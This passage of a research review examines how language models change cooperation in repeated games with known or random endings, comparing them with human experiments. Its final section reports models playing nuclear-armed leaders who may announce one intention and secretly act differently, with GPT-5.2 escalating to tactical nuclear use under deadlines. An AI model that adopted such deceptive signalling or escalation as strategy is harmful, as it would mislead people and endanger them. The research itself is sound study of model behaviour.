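A model can respond to the stated future and still be strongly influenced by the past. In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave the two post-trained versions of each lineage a public goods decision and either showed or hid a record from an earlier game. In a declared last round, contributing loses the player points whatever happened before, so a player who cared only about its own points would ignore the record.

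The models did not ignore it. In the last round, showing the record lowered contributions from about 52% to 36% in the models trained on demonstrations, and from about 47% to 35% in the further-trained ones. The lineages varied widely, and hiding a record also shortens the prompt, which may have had some effect of its own. Still, the result is consistent with reactive behaviour that persists when the models know that nothing follows. (It also fits the "memory curse", an earlier finding that models can cooperate less when they see more past rounds, which Liu and colleagues found to be stronger, on average, after post-training.)

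In the second test, with the record visible, both versions contributed 6 to 7 points more when another round was likely than in the last round. In the first test, which used scripted histories, the corresponding changes were +2.5 and −3.9. The second test used records of real games and somewhat different payoffs, and it asked the models to give their reasons before each choice. Any of these could explain the different results, so the near-zero average in the first test is weak evidence that these models are indifferent to the future in public goods games.

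### A future that the model doesn't know about

An experiment can't show whether a model responds to how long a game will last if the prompt contains no information about it. The prompts in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* never mentioned the length of the game, so the corrected version no longer compares the prisoner's dilemma results with backward induction.

The correction also removed most of an apparent decline in cooperation. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76%, which could have looked like players anticipating the end. But the software limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, often reached the limit before answering. The software recorded every empty reply as a defection, and 1,498 of Kimi's 1,920 moves were recorded this way. Among valid replies, cooperation fell by only about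 5 points between the first rounds and the last.

An invalid reply can therefore look like a strategic choice. The risk is greatest if models write more when they think about the end of a game, because a length limit would then produce false defections where an experimenter expects real ones.

### How experiments separate the motives in people

Economists faced the same problem with human players, and some of their solutions would work for language models. Reuben and Suetens used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. In every round, players made one choice in case the round was the last and another in case the game continued. In each case, the second mover chose one response to cooperation and another to defection. The players learned whether the round was the last only after they had made their choices.

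In games with simultaneous moves, including those of Liu and colleagues, announcing the last round changes what a player expects from later rounds, but it also changes what the player expects its partner to do now. A player that likes to match its partner's cooperation might defect only because the partner seems likely to. Having a second mover choose for the case in which the first mover cooperates removes this confound. If the second mover then cooperates only when the game continues, the later rounds must be the reason.

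The main version of the experiment had 30 second movers. Their most common patterns were these:

| Pattern | If the game continues | In the last round | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | defect | defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | copy the first mover | defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | copy the first mover | copy the first mover | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | cooperate | cooperate | 5% |

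Reputation building accounted for 57% of the second movers' cooperative actions, and strong reciprocity for 14%. Most of their cooperation therefore depended on whether another round would follow. Asking for choices in advance does not seem to have caused this, since players behaved similarly in two control versions that told them beforehand whether the round was the last.

The design also let Reuben and Suetens break down the last-round fall in cooperation of about 33 points. More than half of it, 18.6 points, came from first movers who expected the second mover to defect. Another 13.6 points came from second movers who had been cooperating for strategic reasons, and less than one point came from second movers responding to first movers' defections.

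The continuation probability was 0.60, just below the grim-trigger threshold of 0.61 for the payoffs used, so purely selfish players who knew one another to be selfish could not have sustained cooperation. But a selfish second mover could still gain by building a reputation if a few first movers were strong reciprocators. Under simplifying assumptions, 2.8% of first movers would have been enough. A horizon effect below the threshold may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about the partner rather than an error. An experimenter testing a language model could describe the partner's rule in the prompt, state that the partner has already cooperated this round, and vary only whether another round follows.

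Another way to separate the motives is to surprise some participants with a second interaction. In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) had people play a trust game twice. One group knew about the second game from the start, and the other learned of it only after the first. Only the group that knew could be generous in the first game for the sake of the second. Participants expected some of their partners' generosity to be strategic in this way.

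In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) tested how far people do favours because of past kindness and how far because they hope for favours in return. In each period, a computer proposed a payoff for each of two players. One payoff could be negative, but the sum never was. If either player rejected the proposal, both got nothing, so a player who approved a loss did the other a favour. The first six periods always took place, with payoffs shrinking by a fifth from each to the next. From the sixth period on, the game continued with probability 0.8. Future payoffs therefore had the same relative weight throughout.

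Some participants learned when they had reached the last period. Among participants who met a new partner in each game, those who learned this accepted 11.2% of losing proposals in the last period and 19.4% in earlier periods. Those who did not know which period was last accepted 15.9% in the last period and 15.4% in earlier ones. We would expect this pattern if people did favours largely in the hope of a return.

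The drop did not appear when participants kept the same partner for all ten games. They accepted 24.1% of losing proposals in an announced last period and 22.5% before it, because they were about to start another game with the same person. A language model could also show no drop if its prompt announces the last round but leaves open whether it will meet the partner again.

Past kindness had little direct influence in this experiment. It was a statistically significant predictor for only five of the 121 participants for whom Cabral and colleagues could estimate its effect. But among people who kept the same partner and did not know when a game would end, those whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. In the journal version, Cabral and colleagues (2014) likewise conclude that the favours were mostly forward-looking and that past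 kindness had a subtler effect.

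## Games that may end after any round

People tend to cooperate more when another round is more likely. In a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round a die roll determined whether they played another. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* reports that the students cooperated in about 9% of their choices when there was no second round, 27% when the chance of another round (δ) was 0.5, and 38% when it was 0.75.

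A higher δ also makes games longer on average, so Dal Bó compared these games with others that he announced would last exactly one, two or four rounds, the expected lengths at the three probabilities. In the fixed-length games, students cooperated in 10%, 10% and 21% of their choices, respectively. With two or four expected rounds, a random ending produced much more cooperation than a fixed one. Theory predicts this because when another round is always possible, players have something to lose in every round.

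Pal and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette for the general finding that cooperation is harder to sustain when a game is more likely to stop. This can hold even when cooperation is low, as Dal Bó's students defected more often than they cooperated even at δ = 0.75. A language model would have to match the increase in cooperation, about 28 percentage points, rather than its level.

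### Dal Bó's experiment with language models

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 in a version of the same experiment. The prompt told each model that it was a UCLA undergraduate recruited for a research project, and that 200 points were worth a dollar. Players earned 65 points each if both cooperated and 35 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. For δ = 0.75, the prompt described a four-sided die that ended the game when it showed a 4. Four copies of each model took part in every session, meeting a new partner in each game and giving a reason before each choice.

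The table gives cooperation rates in percent:

| | 1 round announced | 2 rounds announced | 4 rounds announced | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| All six models | 16.2 | 21.4 | 24.0 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
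| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

With the payoffs in the prompt, the grim-trigger threshold is (100−65)/(100−35), or about 0.54. This lies between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, so a player who weighs later rounds has good reason to cooperate more at 0.75. The students' cooperation rose by 10 points between these two values, while the models' average fell slightly.

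The models' average cooperation rate was also twice as high at δ = 0 as in a game announced as one round long, although neither game can have a second round. The researchers suggest that mentioning future rounds in the prompt leads models to cooperate even when no more rounds can happen. Nearly all of the gap comes from the two Claude models. For each of the other four, the two rates differ by less than 10 points, with some higher and some lower at δ = 0. Chance could easily explain these differences, since each model's one-round rate is based on only 32 choices.

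Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strangest case, cooperating almost every time when a die roll decided whether the game ended after each round, but in only about a third of its choices when the prompt announced the number of rounds. It cooperated in the die-roll games even though many of its partners must have been defecting. It seems to have responded to the kind of ending, and hardly at all to the probability of another round or to what its partners did.

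No model showed the students' pattern. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more at δ = 0.5 than at either δ = 0 or δ = 0.75. The flat cooperation rates of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length before answering, are harder to interpret. These models could have taken the future into account and still defected because they expected their partners to defect.

### Asking for one move at a time

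Pal and colleagues kept the history fixed by asking for single moves. They asked the same five models the questions from their main experiment, again fifty times each, but added "After each round the interaction ends with probability" to the prompt, followed by 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. These probabilities give expected lengths of 100, 10, 5 and 2 rounds.

Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at all four probabilities, as it had in the main experiment. It defected only after its partner had exploited it. The table shows how many times out of fifty the other models cooperated in the situations where their answers varied. The first column of numbers comes from the main experiment, where the prompt gave the game's length only as "several rounds".

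| Model and situation | "Several rounds" | 1% chance of ending | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, opening move | 41 | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after mutual cooperation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after mutual defection | 21 | 24 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-5, after exploiting its partner | 27 | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-5, after mutual defection | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 32 |
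| GPT-4o, after mutual defection | 0 | 17 | 17 | 30 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after being exploited | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after exploiting its partner | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after mutual defection | 28 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and GPT-5 both became less cooperative as the game became more likely to end. Gemini mostly stopped opening with cooperation. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation 49 times out of 50 at the highest probability of ending, and it always continued mutual cooperation, but it became less likely to try to restore cooperation after a defection. This makes some sense, because a player who does so risks points now and can recover them only in later rounds.

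A second table in the supplementary data lists estimated strategies and differs from these counts for two models. It puts Gemini's opening cooperation at 98%, 74%, 50% and 46%, a smaller fall than from 49 to 10 in the raw counts. For GPT-4o after mutual defection, it gives 82%, 26%, 54% and 56%. Gemini's cooperation declines in both versions and GPT-4o's goes up and down in both, so the discrepancy affects the size of Gemini's response but not its direction.

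The prompt's exact wording is also unclear. In the main text, the new sentence replaces the one about several rounds, but the supplementary prompt contains both. If the models received both, the prompt with a 50% chance of ending also described an interaction "over several rounds", which could have made the game seem longer than two rounds.

Pal and colleagues also chose settings that make models answer as predictably as possible. For most of the models, they set the *temperature* to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the choice of each word. Fifty identical answers therefore show that a model gives the same answer each time it is given the same prompt, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do if the same game were described differently.

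### When keeping the same rule makes sense

Llama almost always played grim trigger at all four continuation probabilities (δ = 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5). With these payoffs, grim trigger is in equilibrium with itself whenever δ is at least 0.5, so a player who calculated correctly could have made the same choices as one who ignored the future. To find out whether Llama takes the probability into account, an experimenter would have to test a lower δ, such as 0.25, which means a 75% chance of ending after each round.

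Claude's unchanged rule is harder to defend, because a partner who always defects against Forgiver gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. When the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, always defecting earns an expected 301 points and steady cooperation earns 300, so the temptation to defect is negligible. When the chance is 50%, defecting earns about 7.3 points and cooperating earns 6.

Pal and colleagues randomly drew a million rules that choose each move based only on the previous round. They counted how many earned more against a model's strategy than that strategy earned against itself. For Claude's strategy, the share rose from 2% to 22%, 50% and then 100% as the game became more likely to end.

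As a control, Pal and colleagues gave the models the same payoffs in a single-round game, with a prompt that ruled out any further interaction. Llama cooperated in all 50 attempts, Gemini in 8, and Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in none.

Claude always cooperated in the opening move when the game could continue, even with a 50% chance that it would end after that round, but never when there was no later round. Neither case had any earlier rounds to respond to, so this behaviour is anticipatory. The same is true of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Claude's choices depended on whether later rounds were possible, but apparently not on how many were likely, at least when the chance of ending after each round was 50% or lower.

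Llama's rule was in equilibrium at every probability of ending tested, but Llama also cooperated in the control game, where defecting is better whatever the partner does. Its opening cooperation therefore can't be attributed to the prospect of later rounds. Its rule did become much harsher once the prompt mentioned even a 1% chance of ending. But raising that chance to 50% had no further effect, so Llama may have reacted to the added sentence rather than to the length of the game.

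Changing a strategy in the expected direction doesn't guarantee a better one either. If GPT-5 had kept its rule from the main experiment when the chance of ending was 50%, all of the random opponents would have scored higher against it than a copy of itself would. With its adjusted rule, 74% did. But at 10% and 20%, the adjusted rule was easier to exploit than the original, because the mention of an ending had made GPT-5 more forgiving. Gemini's changes helped it more, cutting the share of successful opponents from 32% to 5% when the chance of ending was 50%.

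In a related experiment, Pal and colleagues reused the "several rounds" prompt but changed the payoffs. Players earned 10 points each for mutual cooperation and x each for mutual defection. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 10 + x, while the cooperator earned nothing. Against either grim trigger or tit for tat, cooperation is worthwhile only if the probability of another round is at least x/10, which is 90% when x = 9.

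Gemini opened with cooperation 46 out of 50 times at x = 1 but only 5 times at x = 9. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation, but after mutual defection it cooperated 24 times instead of 49. Claude played Forgiver at every value of x from 0 to 9. It changed strategy only at x = 10, where mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection, and it still opened with cooperation. These declines are consistent with concern for later rounds, but a larger x also raises the immediate gain from defecting, so a model that only weighed immediate points against a preference for cooperation could respond in the same way.

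According to Pal and colleagues, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, an older model, defected in every round when its prompt gave even a very small probability that the game would end. None of the five newer models did this.

### Tournaments with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending

The probabilities in Pal and colleagues' experiment stop at the point where grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested probabilities beyond that point. They ran tournaments in which language models competed with ten classic strategies, including tit for tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and random play. The payoffs were again Axelrod's. Before each move, the prompt included the probability that the match would end after any round and up to twenty rounds of history with the current opponent. The model then wrote a short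 reason and chose its move.

Each main tournament started with a population of 24, made up of two copies of each strategy and two of each of two language models. Every player played every other player once, for a total of 276 matches. Strategies that scored well per move then gained copies, replacing those that scored badly, and the new population played again. Each tournament had five such phases.

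| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Expected rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2% | 96% |

A 30-round limit slightly shortens the longest matches on average. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo played only at the two lower chances of ending. Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

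Gemini's large drop comes at a δ of 0.25, where the incentives change because δ is below the thresholds for both grim trigger and tit for tat. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapted strategically and that GPT-4o mini was comparatively rigid.

Each tournament ran only once, and the opponents changed along with the probability of ending. With a 10% chance of ending, the alternating and random players died out. With a 25% chance, the population didn't change, so Gemini kept meeting players who defected often. This could explain much of its fall in cooperation from 85% to 77%. After a round of mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated again 99% of the time in the 10% tournament and 98% in the 25% one.

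Another tournament shows how much cooperation depends on the opponents. Its games also had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini played against Claude 3 Haiku and only two of the non-AI players. Gemini cooperated 92.5% of the time, about 7 percentage points more than in the main tournament with the same chance of ending. This difference is nearly as large as the one between the 10% and 25% tournaments.

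The drop to 2% cooperation is harder to attribute to opponents' behavior. When the chance of ending is 75%, about three-quarters of moves are opening moves, which players make before they know anything about their opponent. Even if all of Gemini's cooperative moves had been openings, it would have opened with cooperation only about 3% of the time. It could hardly have reached 85% overall in the 10% tournament without opening with cooperation far more often. For opening moves, the history was empty in both tournaments, but the prompts gave different probabilities. This is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash used the stated probability, although testing three values isn't enough to show where it would switch from cooperating to defecting.

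There is much less evidence about how Gemini responded to a cooperative partner when the game was likely to end. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that in the 75% tournament, Gemini never cooperated in the round after mutual cooperation. But its overall cooperation rate implies that it cooperated only about thirty times in that tournament, and another round would have followed only about a quarter of those moves.

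GPT-4o mini's increase to 96% could come from the shorter matches, although it looks like a response in the wrong direction. In the longer tournaments, the model cooperated only 16% to 19% of the time after an opponent had exploited it. A one-round match leaves no room for such retaliation, so GPT-4o mini's average could have risen even if it followed the same rule. The 96% is also based on only 194 decisions, because GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase.

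Still, nearly all of those decisions were cooperative, although defecting in that tournament gave a higher payoff even against a grim-trigger partner. Whatever caused the increase, GPT-4o mini did not make the change that the incentives favoured.

### One-shot and repeated trust games

A simpler test compares a single round with the first round of a longer game. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) does this with a trust game. A sender and a receiver each start with 12 points. The sender can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the receiver gets three times that amount, and the receiver can then return any amount. A receiver who cares only about points returns nothing in a single round, so a sender who expects this sends nothing.

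The models were ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini), in the web versions available between November 2023 and January 2024. They played a one-round game, a six-round game, and a game of up to six rounds that ended early if a die showed a six. Ou and colleagues compared the results with data from an earlier experiment with 82 women.

In the one-shot game, people and all three models sent about half of their points. People sent substantially more in the first round of the six-round game. Claude was the only model that also sent more, at over 60%, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard stayed at around 50%. As receivers, people returned 17% of what they had in the one-shot game and 34% in the first round of the repeated one. ChatGPT-4 also returned more when the game was repeated.

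In the game with the die, Claude no longer gave more than it did in the one-shot game. The game with the die lasts about four rounds on average, with a five-in-six chance of a second round, so a sender who gives more because of later rounds should still give more than in a one-shot game. Claude's giving varied even more when Ou and colleagues told it to play as a selfish person. It sent 20% of its points in the one-shot game, 66% in the six-round game and 18% in the game with the die. Ou and colleagues conclude that responses like these were probably random and not a stable trait.

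ChatGPT-4 was more consistent when given a persona. When told to be selfish, it sent 23% in the one-shot game and 35% in the six-round game. It also sent more in the game with the die than in the one-shot game. This may be because the instruction gives the model a clear goal, which makes later rounds worth considering.

These results are limited evidence of how models decide against a partner, because each model played against itself, with thirty one-shot games or five longer ones in a single request. The model may have been writing out a plausible series of games instead of choosing each move in response to another player's.

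### Newer models

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues varied δ for a set of models that included the more recent GPT-5.2. When players met the same partner repeatedly, cooperation was insensitive to δ. When players changed partners but carried a record of their past behaviour, they cooperated more when δ was lower. Tewolde and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a record is worth less to a player with fewer rounds left to benefit from it.

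Insensitivity to δ can have different causes in different games. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model often defected in the first round, even though they would meet the same partner again. A model that usually defects from the start can't cooperate much less when δ falls. For such a model, the more informative test is whether it starts cooperating when δ is well above the threshold and its partner is known to reciprocate.

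## Games with a known last round

In a game that may end after any round, the best move depends on what a player expects from its partner, so a model's choices may be sensible even if they don't take δ into account. In an announced last round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so the player doesn't have to calculate a threshold or guess the partner's strategy. If its only goal is to maximize its own points, cooperating in that round is a mistake.

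A model that cooperates for nine rounds of a ten-round game and defects in the last has probably taken the end into account, unless its partner has just started defecting. Cooperation in the last round is harder to interpret, because a model may take the end into account and still cooperate.

People usually defect in the final round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Affonso, citing a 2018 study by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel among others, puts human cooperation in that round at 10 to 20%, after a decline over the earlier rounds.

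### Exactly ten rounds or at least ten

Besides asking for single moves, Pal and colleagues had their five models play whole games, one for each of the 15 pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. The prompts listed every earlier round and gave the number of the current one. The researchers told the models that the interaction "lasts at least 10 rounds" in one set of games and "lasts 10 rounds" in the other.

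With "at least", every model cooperated in every round. With exactly ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did the same. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games.

For GPT-5, this comes close to an ideal test. Nobody had defected before round ten, so its two round-ten prompts contained the same history, payoffs and round number, and differed only in whether they included the words "at least". GPT-5's move depended on the stated future, so the move was anticipatory. GPT-5 also benefited from defecting against each of the other models, finishing with 32 points to their 27. Against its copy, both sides defected at the end and finished with 28.

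The other four models each passed up 2 points in the last round whenever their partner cooperated. This may be because the prompt allowed only a single character with no explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage could not reason before answering. GPT-5 ran with high reasoning effort, which fits this explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and it cooperated to the end.

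The experiment was small, with one game per pairing and one prompt wording. The models again ran on settings that make their output predictable, so GPT-5's five games amount to little more than one observation.

### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

Affonso's dataset is much larger, with 7,668 ten-round sequences from 25 models. The prompts gave the current round and the total, as in "round 1 of 10", and labelled the moves with neutral letters. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, their own copies, and fixed programs such as tit for tat and grim trigger. The nine larger models played only the fixed programs, once per program in each game.

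The table shows cooperation rates in percent for nine of the 25 models.

| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100 | 69.0 | 74.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 68.9 | 75.6 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
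| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro gives the clearest result. It cooperated in 33 of its 61 sequences in round nine and in none in round ten. Its partners can't have caused this, because none of the thirteen programs used in the prisoner's dilemma uses the number of rounds remaining to choose its moves. A model that only reacted to its partner would have cooperated about as often in round ten as in round nine.

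Affonso sorts models into three types: those that cooperate in more than half of final rounds, those whose cooperation falls from above 50% in round nine to below 10% in round ten, and those that stay below 20% throughout. These cut-offs separate some models that behaved similarly. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't qualify for the second type because they were cooperating less than half the time by round nine, but both then stopped almost completely in round ten, as Gemini 3 Pro did. GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning stage, so last-round defection doesn't require one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits none of the three types. Its cooperation fell by nearly half in the last round, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, showed no drop.

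GPT-5 Nano's consistent defection is weak evidence about foresight, because a player would defect throughout whether it had reasoned backward from round ten to round one or treated every round as the only one. Affonso favors the second explanation. Distinguishing the two would require an open-ended game with a partner known to reciprocate.

The rates pool several games, and defecting in the last round isn't always the better move in every game. In one, players harvest from a shared stock of 100 units, and everyone gets nothing if they take more than 70 in total. If the other player takes 50, taking more than 20 leaves both with nothing, even in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro's 0% therefore doesn't show that it made the better move all 61 times, but the sudden change still suggests that it was responding to the announced ending.

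### Why Claude's cooperation declines

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate falls from 100% in round one to 57% in round ten. By far the largest drop, 29 points, comes in round two, so the decline does not look like gradual preparation for the last round.

The obvious cause is the partners' opening moves. Of the thirteen programs in the prisoner's dilemma, at least three always defect in the first round and another does so half the time. If a model cooperated with all thirteen in the first round and then copied each partner's previous move, its cooperation would fall by about 27 percentage points in round two. Opus 4.6 played very similarly, cooperating 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner defected, across all its games.

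The cause of the later decline, from 79% in round five to 56% in round nine, is less certain. A model that defects on a cooperative partner about 7% of the time will eventually set off grim trigger and start cycles of retaliation with tit for tat. Cooperation would then fall even if the model ignored the approaching end. Opus 4.6 may also have become slightly more likely to defect because the end was near. Affonso reports responses to partners' moves only as averages over whole games, which can't separate these two explanations.

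Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before, in 41 of 72 sequences (57%) compared with 40. If about 59% of its partners cooperated in round nine, its usual responses would produce that 57% rate. Most of its last-round defections could therefore be retaliation, and it may have cooperated with nearly every partner that was still cooperating. That would be more striking than the 57% suggests, because a player interested only in points should have defected against all of them.

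### One step back from the end

Defecting in the last round takes only one step of foresight. A player using full backward induction would also defect in round nine and every earlier round. GPT-5 never defected before round ten, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated exactly as often in round nine as in round eight. Pal and colleagues conclude that none of their models applied backward induction.

But stopping after one step can be the better choice. Suppose both sides have cooperated for eight rounds, and the partner will cooperate in round nine but defect in round ten if the player defects in round nine. Let q be the probability that the partner defects in round ten unprovoked. A player who waits until round ten to defect earns 3 points and then, on average, 5(1−q) + q, for a total of 8 − 4q. A player who defects in round nine earns 5 points and then 1, for a total of 6. Waiting is better whenever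 q is below 0.5.

In the games of Pal and colleagues, the four other models never defected first, so GPT-5 was right to wait until the last round to defect against them. Defecting a round earlier would have scored more only against its own copy, with 30 points instead of 28. The fixed programs that faced Gemini 3 Pro didn't plan for the end either. So neither experiment gave a model much reason to think more than one step back from the last round, and neither can show whether it could have. A better test would be to tell the model that its partner always defects in the last round and see what it does in round nine.

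In 1982, the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson explained why even selfish, rational players might cooperate until late in a game of known length. Their argument relies on a little doubt about how the partner will play. Suppose a player thinks its partner plays tit for tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. The player is choosing between two plans for a ten-round game. The first is to defect in every round. The second is to cooperate in round one, copy the partner's previous move through round nine, and defect in round ten.

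| Plan | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | 14 | 10 |
| Cooperate first, copy, defect in round ten | 32 | 9 |

The second plan risks 1 point for a chance p of gaining 18. It is better on average if 18p is greater than 1 − p, which is true when p is above about 5.3%.

The partner can reason in the same way. A selfish partner that defects early reveals that it isn't playing tit for tat and loses later cooperation, so it does better to act like a tit-for-tat player for most of the game. Each side can therefore expect cooperation even from a selfish partner, at least until the last few rounds. The number of these final rounds depends on the payoffs and on p, but doesn't keep growing as the game gets longer.

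As Affonso says, the Gemini 3 pattern is consistent with this account. But a much simpler rule, such as cooperating with cooperators until the last round and then defecting, would produce the same moves. The equilibrium argument shows that nine rounds of cooperation followed by one defection needn't be a failure to reason further, but not that Gemini arrived at the pattern by thinking about its reputation.

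### Why a model might cooperate in the last round

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", worth choosing for its own sake, and notes that their written reasons include fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. Affonso also allows that these models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction.

If it is a value, it would have to be a wish to repay cooperation, even at a cost, rather than to cooperate in general, because Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated with a partner that had just defected. Reuben and Suetens found that such strong reciprocity is rare in people.

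Pal and colleagues ran a single-round control with the same incentives as the last of ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o never cooperated in the control but always cooperated in round ten, which a general preference for cooperation can't explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were similar. Llama always cooperated in the control too, so its cooperation in round ten may not need a separate explanation.

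Something about the longer game must have made the difference for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They may have been reciprocating nine rounds of cooperation, or just continuing a pattern, or they may have failed to connect "lasts 10 rounds" near the top of the prompt with "Round 10" near the bottom. The last explanation is less plausible for the Claude models in Affonso's experiment, because their prompts put the current round and the total side by side. Adding "no further round follows this one" to the prompt could test this explanation. But a plain announcement doesn't always change much. The small models tested by Liu and colleagues mostly kept contributing in a declared last round of a public goods game.

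The experimenter could separate repayment from habit by inventing a record in which the partner has always cooperated and the model has always defected. A model that repays cooperation should then cooperate, and one that repeats its own past moves should defect.

A model may also not treat the announced end as final. The ten-round prompt gave the length of the interaction but didn't rule out another one later, whereas the single-round prompt included the line "There is no further interaction with the other agent." That line might explain the difference between the two results just as well as the nine rounds of history. People also care about what happens after the official end, as Cabral and colleagues' participants did when they were about to start another game with the same partner. Adding the line about no further interaction to the tenth-round prompt would be an easy way to test whether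 it affects the models.

These explanations lead to different predictions outside the laboratory. A model that repays cooperation should keep doing so even when it knows the relationship is over. A model that overlooked the ending might start defecting as soon as someone points it out, and a later version that reasons more carefully might also defect.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A known ending can also change behaviour in games with much more complex choices. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

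On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. They picked from 30 options, ranging from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. The simulation scored each option between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

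Nine games had no deadline apart from a known maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines between turns 12 and 20, at which point the side with more territory would win. Escalating on the final turn of such a game resembles defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains ground and the opponent has no turn left to respond. A deadline also makes a losing position final, which gives the side behind another reason to gamble.

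GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in the open-ended games, equivalent to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Excluding games against its own copy, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline.

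The other models didn't respond in the same way. Claude's median peak was around 850 with or without a deadline, but it won all six of its open-ended games and two of six with deadlines. Gemini won one of four open-ended games and three of eight with deadlines.

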